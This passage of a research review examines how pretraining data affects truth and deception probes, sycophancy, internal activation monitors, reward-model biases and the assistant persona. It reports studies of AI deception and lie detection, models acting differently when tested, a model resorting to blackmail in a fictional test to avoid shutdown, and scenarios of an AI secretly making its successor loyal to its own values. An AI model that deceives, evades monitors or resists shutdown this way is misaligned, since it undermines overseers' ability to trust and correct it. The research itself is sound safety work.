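| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The two phases overlap here, probably because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. The separation built up gradually over many layers, and layer normalization did not seem to create it. The mechanism in large models may be quite different from the one in the synthetic models.

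AUC fell by 0.05 at step 130,000 and then recovered, although the training mixture had not changed. The untrained model had an AUC of 0.383, when it should have scored around 0.5. In a test like this, a difference of a few hundredths between models trained on different mixtures could easily be noise.

### Several kinds of truth

A developer who finds a truth direction in a new model also needs to know which statements it covers. Poulis and colleagues, who found that probes in early layers could pick up sentence form instead of truth, also compared tasks in Llama and Gemma chat models. Probes could classify simple statements about cities as true or false from the early or middle layers onward. They could do this only from later layers for arithmetic, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and for statements that required counting.

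These tasks didn't all share one direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on single facts worked well on negated facts and on pairs of facts, but not on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. On these five-city statements, a probe trained on two-city versions had an AUC of 0.57, while one trained on five-city versions reached 0.82. The model therefore did encode which five-city statements were true, but a probe trained on easier statements couldn't detect it. Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

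When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction also changed, becoming almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, so the main change came from asking the model to judge the statement. For arithmetic, the directions with and without the instruction were more alike in the last layers.

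A developer should therefore keep the prompt identical when comparing two mixtures and report results for each kind of statement separately. A mixture with more mathematics and less encyclopedic text might make arithmetic truth easier to decode and factual truth harder, and an average over both could hide these changes.

### Detecting lies

Deception is harder to detect with a probe because a lie and an honest answer may use the same words. The hardest dataset in Liars' Bench contains replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it answered correctly in earlier tests. On these replies, the benchmark's standard probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 had an AUC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues found that a similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the lies well but caught none of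 them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

Good rankings on this dataset can also mislead, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without looking at the model's activations. To control for this, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." In that comparison, directions from role-play, which contrast deceptive characters with honest ones, did no better in Llama than random directions could.

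A direction based on the model's knowledge did better. The researchers chose questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, and added the same scripted denial after each. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a direction for denying something the model knows. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies clearly in two of four models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies across the benchmark in any model.

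This test would need new labels if the pretraining data changed. Its hazardous questions come from WMDP, a question set on which O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed much less knowledge. If a developer removes dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data, "I do not know the answer" may become an honest reply instead of a lie. A developer who kept the old labels would then count a missed lie each time the probe correctly classified that reply as honest.

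Probes trained on one kind of deception sometimes detect other kinds. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors trained on one dataset worked reasonably well on another in Llama models, but in Qwen models, detectors that caught 90% of the lies also flagged more than 30% of the truthful responses. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 types of deception. The probe for a given type ranked among the three best at detecting it for only 8 of the 16 types, which suggests that the probes partly detect something many types of deception share.

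Evidence from different model families is more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) converted activations into relative codes, a method related to Bakker and Louizos's, and applied deception probes from one family to another without retraining. The AUC was between 0.87 and 0.98 for all six combinations. Model families usually have different pretraining mixtures, so this suggests that some representation of deception can form from quite different text. However, the prompts that elicited lies differed from the honest prompts, and a probe might respond to that difference. The study controlled for length in its tests across languages, but other differences between the prompts could also reveal which ones elicited lies.

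### Sycophancy from pretraining to release

Sycophancy is a related failure in which a model changes its answer to suit a user who has offered no new evidence. Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining, in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, the largest study of how sycophancy develops. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". A simulated user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. Huang and Cai measured capitulation as how much disagreement, compared with a neutral remark, raised the probability that the model abandoned its verdict.

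Most of the models were already sycophantic before post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, capitulation rose from 24 to 59 percentage points during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mixture. In Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points during SFT. Huang and Cai caution that other aspects of training changed at the same time, so the new data may not be the only cause. Just before midtraining, Olmo 3 also changed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark, so its verdicts were already unstable.

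Post-training had much more influence than pretraining on which questions a model changed its answer to under pressure. Two chat models built on the same Llama-3.1-8B base judged a story about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in one model, but only from 49% to 60% in the other. In a broader comparison, the researchers used earlier versions of a finished model to predict which questions it would be swayed on most, after accounting for its behavior without pressure. The DPO checkpoint explained 85% to 98% of the remaining variation, while the base model explained at most 15%.

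A developer can therefore check a base model for a large rise in sycophancy, but has to repeat the test after post-training to find the questions where it occurs. Adding a readout of the base model's activations improved the predictions somewhat, but the base model was still less useful than the later checkpoints.

Huang and Cai did not measure truth directions, so their results don't show whether a model that gives in and changes its answer also changes its internal representation of which answer is true. Running a truth probe during the same test on factual claims would help distinguish the two cases. If the probe still scored the original answer as more likely to be true, the new answer would contradict the model's own representation of the truth, and a deception monitor should detect that mismatch.

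### How much developers rely on internal monitors

Leading companies already use models' activations to help monitor them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of its internal monitoring. The layers above are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, further automated investigation, and people who respond.

Demand for such monitors is growing because a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI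 Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

One tool of this kind, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. The tool doesn't need labelled lies, but both of its parts start as copies of the model they explain, so a developer who pretrains again on a new data mixture would probably have to retrain the tool.

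### What a mixture experiment would have to vary

Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of true text only in their synthetic data. Testing the hypothesis in a more realistic mixture would require varying the amount of false text separately from how the false statements are arranged and whether their style reveals them. The table shows four possible mixtures and how much the entropy calculation predicts a model would gain from checking facts in each.

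| Mixture | False statements | Arrangement | Style | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | In wholly false documents | Same as true text | 0.47 bits |
| B | 1% | In wholly false documents | Same as true text | 0.08 bits |
| C | 10% | Scattered at random | Same as true text | None |
| D | 10% | In wholly false documents | Distinctive | None |

Comparing A with B would test the effect of filtering. Comparing A with C would test the hypothesis, because both contain the same number of false statements but only A's are clustered. If probes found an equally strong truth direction in both models, clustering could not be the main cause. In model D, a probe might do well on text in the two familiar styles but fail on false statements in the style of the true documents.

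All four mixtures should state each correct fact equally often, or a difference in knowledge could look like a difference in the representation of truth. Invented facts, like the biographies that Gu and colleagues used, would make this easy to control. Researchers would also need to train each model from several random starts and to test several checkpoints, since less false text may only delay the direction's appearance.

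To also study deception, the researchers would give all the models the same post-training and test separately which questions each model can answer. They could then have each model claim, in identical words, not to know an answer, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely. If filtering weakened the truth probe but not the deception probe, the two would depend on different representations, and a developer would have to check both after every change to the data mixture.

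## Reward models: what they keep from the base model

Developers make a reward model by retraining a language model, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. They use the reward model's scores to train other models, so a bias it keeps from pretraining can spread to those models.

### From language model to reward model

A language model's output layer turns its final activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers usually replace that layer with a linear one that produces a single number. The score for answer y to prompt x is

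r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b,

where h is the list of final-layer activations at the end of the answer. This has the same form as a linear probe, except that training also adjusts the network that produces h.

The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The Bradley-Terry model converts the two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

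Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimizes

L = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves those differences unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

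A reward model's training loss directly constrains only how it scores the answers compared in its training data. Suppose the data compares clear explanations with muddled ones, but never compares an answer that praises independence with one that praises friendship. The reward model will still score the independence and friendship answers differently, and the difference will depend largely on how the starting model represents them.

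Some developers add a training stage between pretraining and human feedback. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that reward models learned more efficiently from human feedback after training on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Forum text can therefore shape a reward model in both pretraining and this added stage, so a developer who cuts it from the pretraining mixture may still be using it in the comparisons.

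### Ten reward models and two kinds of words

The "Love" and "Freedom" results come from a method called exhaustive token search. Researchers ask a question that calls for a one-word answer, have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and rank the tokens by score. In earlier work with ten reward models, the choice of Llama or Gemma as the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their rankings differed.

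To see whether this reflected a broader difference in values, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing ever and half for the worst, in varied wording. Scoring the whole vocabulary for every prompt would have taken too much compute, so the main comparison used words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships ("family", "friendship").

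When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings were normally distributed, a random result from the family with the higher average would exceed a random result from the other about 61% of the time.

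Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. This makes it more likely that the scores reflect something like a value, because a model that gave "success" a high score in any context would also rank it highly as the worst thing. The results were less clear for the second list, which covers five moral themes. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity had the same direction for both questions, so they may reflect a general tendency to score those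 words higher or lower.

Model size is another possible cause in this sample. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the pretrained models

To look for the source, the researchers compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama ranked agency words higher as the best thing, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and these rankings again reversed for the worst thing. The pretrained versions of both models showed the same pattern, so it existed before instruction tuning.

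They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward model in its own right. The argument starts from reinforcement learning, where developers usually reward good answers but penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, π₀. They look for the model π that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL measures how far π's probabilities are from π₀'s, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The solution is

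π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + (1/β) ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of any comparison, as a constant does in the Bradley-Terry model. (The paper puts β where this derivation gives 1/β. Since β is positive, the ranking of answers is the same either way.)

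The formula applies to almost any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. If π₀ is Gemma and π is Llama, the log ratio is the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

In practice, the raw log ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the token's average probability. If the probability is p in the first model and q in the second, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

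MWLR = ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p).

A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 has a weighted score of 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a log ratio five times as large, but its weighted score is only about 0.000000003.

As a check, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and tested several formulas for detecting the change. The weighted ratio was one of the two that recovered the words most reliably. Between the original Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, at 0.50, and "Love" had −0.39, the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, though these comparisons used a single question.

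This shows that the language models differ in the same way as the reward models, but not how the difference carries over. Building a reward model normally involves replacing the output layer that produces token probabilities with a new layer that outputs a score. The new layer reads the same final activations, so the difference may already be present in them. Freezing the rest of the network and training only the new layer on preference pairs would test this. If the difference still appeared, it would have to come from the existing representations.

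The solution for π also shows that a base model can influence the final assistant twice, as the starting point for reinforcement learning and through the reward. Suppose a base model gives "freedom" twice the probability of "love", and a reward model built from it scores "freedom" higher by 0.5. With β = 2, reinforcement learning multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e, raising it from 2 to about 5.4. If the reward model scored the words equally, the ratio would stay at 2.

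### How much preference data offsets the starting model

Public reward models differ in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings. They used one dataset of about 77,000 pairs and subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a much larger one.

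On the 77,000 pairs, the difference between the two reward models was largest at the start of training. It shrank over the first few thousand steps as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings stabilized about a third of the way through training, but a difference remained. Training made two passes through the data, so by that point the models had been trained on only about two-thirds of the pairs. Training on the remaining third, and then on the full set again, did not eliminate the difference.

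The final difference did depend on the amount of data, and on which models the researchers compared.

| Starting models | Preference pairs | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely offset |
| Llama and Qwen | 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | More than 630,000 | Large |

The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and this bias did not weaken during training on the 77,000 pairs. The models in the last row were trained with a different method, which keeps the original output layer and adds a penalty to preserve the model's ability to generate text. That penalty may also preserve the starting model's biases, but nobody has trained a matching pair of models without it.

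A developer therefore can't treat 100,000 pairs as a general threshold. Each result appears to come from one run per setting, and training used LoRA, which limits changes to the network more than full fine-tuning does. The content of the pairs probably matters too, since a million comparisons of computer programs might do little to change how a model scores "freedom" and "love".

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of content directly, though in language models that answer questions, not reward models. They trained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. The versions ranged from almost always giving the Republican answer to almost always giving the Democratic one. Further supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers removed the preference from every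 version. DPO on balanced answers barely changed each version's preference, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral.

DPO's implicit reward for an answer is the log ratio between its probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model. If each of two answers is preferred in half the comparisons, the best fit gives both the same reward, so their probabilities change by the same factor and the model keeps its original preference. An ordinary reward model doesn't score answers relative to a starting model, so the best fit to the same comparisons gives both answers equal scores. Balanced comparisons on a subject should therefore remove an inherited bias more easily from a reward model than from a model trained with DPO. A bias could still remain on subjects the comparisons don't cover.

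### What comparisons between model families leave open

Part of what the reward models kept from their base models was already there by the end of pretraining. But the data mixture may not be the cause, because Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, tokenizer and instruction tuning.

The same problem affects the closest study of language models trained with feedback. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama chat models on two feedback datasets with two methods, DPO and PPO (a form of reinforcement learning), giving eight combinations. They then asked each model what a speaker would say to a friend whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

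The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The feedback dataset shifted the models' weights, but Qwen still gave more weight to information than Llama did. The paper attributes this lasting difference to the choice of base model and pretraining data, but its design can't separate their effects.

The four models did converge on one measure when trained with PPO, all projecting a similar balance between informing and being kind. With DPO, Qwen projected almost pure informativeness. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, which was built on Llama. Sharing a reward model might have brought the different starting models closer together, but Murthy and colleagues did not test this.

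In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky swapped fine-tuning data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question influences the answer. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. This rules out fine-tuning data as the main source of the pattern, but OLMo and T5 also have quite different architectures, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data. Pretraining the same model on different corpora would have done so, but they considered that "costly and unrealistic".

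Post-training can make a large difference even when the pretraining is identical. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how often each gave the better of two answers the higher score.

| Starting model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
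| Llama-3.1-8B base model | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| After SFT | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| After SFT and DPO | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| After SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 83.5% |

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models built on post-trained versions of Llama outperformed one built on the base model. A developer who compares two mixtures by building reward models from finished chat models could therefore mistake a change in post-training for an effect of the mixture.

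Ahrabian and colleagues also looked for a link between reward models and pretraining data. Most developers don't publish their pretraining mixtures, so the team estimated each model's exposure to five sources, including GitHub, books and Wikipedia, from the probability it assigned to 200,000 documents from each. Adding these estimates to a formula that predicts reward-model accuracy cut the formula's average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. This suggests a link, but more capable models assign higher probability to most text, including text they never trained on, so the estimates may partly measure general ability.

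### Reward models from matched bases

No published study appears to have trained reward models from base models that differ only in their data mixture. *GRAM* (2025), one of two experiments that come fairly close, varied the unlabelled data that a reward model trains on before it learns from labelled preferences. After training on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, the model's accuracy was 56.5% without this extra stage, 67.4% when the stage's data excluded summaries, and 74.7% when the stage used 100,000 unlabelled pairs of summaries. Data without preference labels can therefore affect how well a reward model learns, though this stage used pairs of responses and came after ordinary pretraining.

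Longpre and colleagues varied pretraining itself, and their models trained to identify toxicity closely resemble reward models. They also pretrained four otherwise matched models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as classifying the politics of tweets. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, each year of mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, even after fine-tuning on data from the same period as the test. In models with 20 million parameters, the drop was only 0.08 points, another sign that tests on very small models can miss effects of the data.

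Research on group-robust preference training addresses a different problem. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the idea behind group DRO to groups of people, and reduces the preference loss for the worst-served group. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model for the worst-case distribution within a set distance of its preference data. *TPO* (2026) points out that group DRO treats the data within each group as fixed, and tries to account for changes in that data too. These methods change the preference stage and not the pretraining mixture, so they could reduce an inherited bias only if it raised the loss on some of the available preference pairs.

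The missing experiment would need at least three base models with the same architecture, tokenizer and number of training tokens. Two would be trained on the old mixture from different random initializations, and the third on the new mixture. Researchers would give all three the same instruction tuning, then train reward models from each on identical sets of preference pairs of several sizes, such as 13,000, 50,000 and 100,000. The difference between the two old-mixture models would show how much variation to expect by chance. A difference between the old-mixture and new-mixture models would count as an effect of the data only if it were larger than that.

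With a shared tokenizer, the researchers could compare scores for the entire vocabulary. One-word answers reveal little about safety, so the tests should also include pairs of full answers, such as a refusal and a helpful reply to a harmless question about killing a Python process. Building reward models from the untuned base models as well would show whether instruction tuning hides or adds to the effect.

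Pretraining would take nearly all the compute. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU-hours to train reward models from 40 starting models, or roughly 110 hours each, including the learning-rate search. Using existing models could reduce the compute further. Reward models built on the 4chan-trained models from Li and colleagues could show whether exposure to abusive text changes how harshly a model scores it, although those models aren't exactly matched.

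A developer who changes the pretraining mixture can score the new model's answers directly with the old reward model. An old probe can't be reused this way, because it takes a model's activations as input, whereas a reward model takes text. Keeping the old reward model prevents the new base model from influencing the reward, although the new model's biases still affect the starting point for reinforcement learning. The new model may also write answers unlike those the old reward model was trained on, so the developer should first collect some human comparisons of those answers and check that the old reward model's scores still agree with them.

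## Text about AI systems and the character a model adopts

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, from science fiction about rebellious machines to research papers on deceptive models. A finished assistant may draw on these descriptions when it predicts what an AI would do next. If most of them show AI systems lying or seizing power, the model could learn to behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Anthropic has offered it as an explanation for why one of its models, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that the company mainly blamed internet text about evil, self-preserving AI.

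Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, changing the pretraining data changes which characters are available to select.

### Adding documents about AI

The main controlled test comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, using four mixtures:

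- unfiltered text;
- filtered text, with documents about AI removed by a word list and replaced by repeats of other documents;
- unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave;
- unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages.

For the evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each gives an AI system a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the aligned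 choice, and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The documents included news stories, research papers and film summaries. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when told in the prompt that it was an AI. All four models had the same post-training (SFT and DPO).

| Mixture | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
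|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment rate on the article questions from 45% to 9%, a much larger effect than filtering had. Post-training narrowed the gap between the models trained with and without these documents from about 36 points to 29, or to 24 when the models were also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

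Documents about misbehaving AI raised the base model's rate by only six percentage points, and after post-training that model did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found for toxic text. But documents of this kind aren't reliably harmless. When they appeared only in midtraining, the rate was 67% in the base model and still 47% after post-training.

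Documents about well-behaved AI also reduced misalignment when they were added late in training. The researchers trained one model on an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of them from synthetic documents of this kind. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.9%, then rose to 14.4% after post-training, close to the 12.4% of the model that had seen about ten times as many such documents throughout.

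The average score on seven benchmarks of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. The largest drops were on easy science questions (from 85% to 74%) and physical common sense (from 66% to 55%). Each model was trained only once, so some of this may be chance.

The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, and all four models were susceptible to it. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

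### How closely the test resembles the documents

Random guessing would give a misalignment rate of 50% on these questions, so the unfiltered base model's 45% may reflect uncertainty more than a learned tendency to misbehave. A rate of 9% is far from chance, so the model clearly learned something from the documents about well-behaved AI. What it learned could be narrow, though, such as the expectation that an AI in this kind of story picks the responsible option. The textbook questions only partly rule this out, because the same model wrote them in the same format about similar risks.

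The synthetic documents are also more uniform than natural text about AI. They typically set up a dilemma and report what the AI chose and why it rejected the alternative. When Tice and colleagues instead used long fictional stories with admirable AI characters, these worked much less well. The experiment therefore reveals little about how adding a few more science fiction novels would affect a model. The filtered model is better evidence about the effect of natural text, but the word list used to filter its data removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including many technical and news articles, and losing those could also have affected the model.

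OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a control on neither. All three then went through reasoning training with no safety data. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copy trained on well-behaved AI did best and the copy trained on misbehaving AI did worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller.

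On most of the chat tests, which included deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic, the two copies with extra documents scored about equally, and at least as well as the control. On agentic tests, such as whether a model cheats on impossible coding tasks, the three averages did not differ significantly. Either the effect never extended far beyond the original questions or reasoning training removed it. The two copies were trained on the documents only after pretraining, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from earlier exposure.

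Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training Claude on synthetic documents about its constitution, a written statement of the values it should have, improved its behaviour on agentic tests that the training did not cover. Some of the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. No published experiment has varied text about AI throughout the pretraining of a frontier model, so the size of the effect at that scale is unknown.

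### Persona directions and where they come from

Tice and colleagues measured their models' choices but not the models' activations, so their results can't show whether their documents changed the models' concept of good conduct or only linked the idea of an AI assistant more closely to a concept the models already had. Evidence about the models' internal representations has to come from other work.

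Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Researchers find the direction for a trait such as malice in the same way as a harm direction, by comparing responses that show the trait with responses that show its opposite. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The team could extract a working direction after 0.22% of training, or about 13 billion tokens. Directions from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. In another model, Apertus, most of the early directions for malice had almost no effect on the chat model.

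Because these directions form early, a developer who changes only the last stage of the data mixture will probably adjust existing traits instead of creating new ones. The study didn't vary the training data, so it doesn't show which text produces the directions.

Text about people may shape the character a model adopts as much as text about AI does. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) steered two base models with the direction that corresponds to the assistant character in their chat versions. The base models then tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. The character's association with being an AI seems to come mostly from post-training.

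Researchers have linked persona directions to kinds of text, but have not shown that any particular pretraining source creates them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, and found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly were quotes from morally questionable characters.

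Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended this approach to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They identified features that made the models misbehave when steered, then took 23 of them and searched a million web documents from the Olmo 3 data for text that activated them. The top documents included pages about fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic opinion posts. But a document that activates a feature in a finished model did not necessarily help create that feature, and the four models' actual pretraining data isn't public. Testing whether such documents create the features would require adding or removing them during pretraining, which the team could not afford.

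### What document screening can miss

Filtering out the documents that activate harmful persona features could be both too broad and too narrow, as Vetter and colleagues' next experiment shows. They fine-tuned models on the human-written documents after cleaning up the formatting and adding a matching question to each. The highest rate of misaligned answers in any run was 4.6%, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. They then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, 10.4% of one model's answers were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. When the new questions and answers were inspired by randomly chosen documents instead, 4.0% of answers were misaligned.

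The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style. A topic filter would discard many stories and blog posts that do little harm by themselves. It would also miss much of the relevant text, because for some of the features no single topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top documents. More generally, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

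Another disadvantage of filtering out text about AI is that the model may learn little about misalignment. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a member of the team argued that such a model would be worse at helping with safety research and at advising policymakers about AI risk.

### Describing the character a developer wants

A developer can also add text that describes the intended character. Model Spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, does this between pretraining and alignment training. Its documents discuss the developer's specification for the model's behaviour and can influence how the model generalizes from ambiguous examples later in training. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, general discussions of how AI should behave did little to protect refusal behaviour when added at the end of pretraining.

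*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this kind of training is. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on documents about the charter, within a budget of 190 million tokens, and then on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. In test cases where the policies disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

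Replacing 164 of those examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

When the later examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, the charter documents also raised compliance with the other two, from 19% to 53% in the largest model but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI following them. Most of these results come from one run in an artificial setting, though real post-training data probably contains conflicting examples too.

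Shaping the assistant's character earlier in training may help. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant character responds to the text in light of a written constitution. The comments increased the number of training tokens by only 0.55%. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another only in the final stage.

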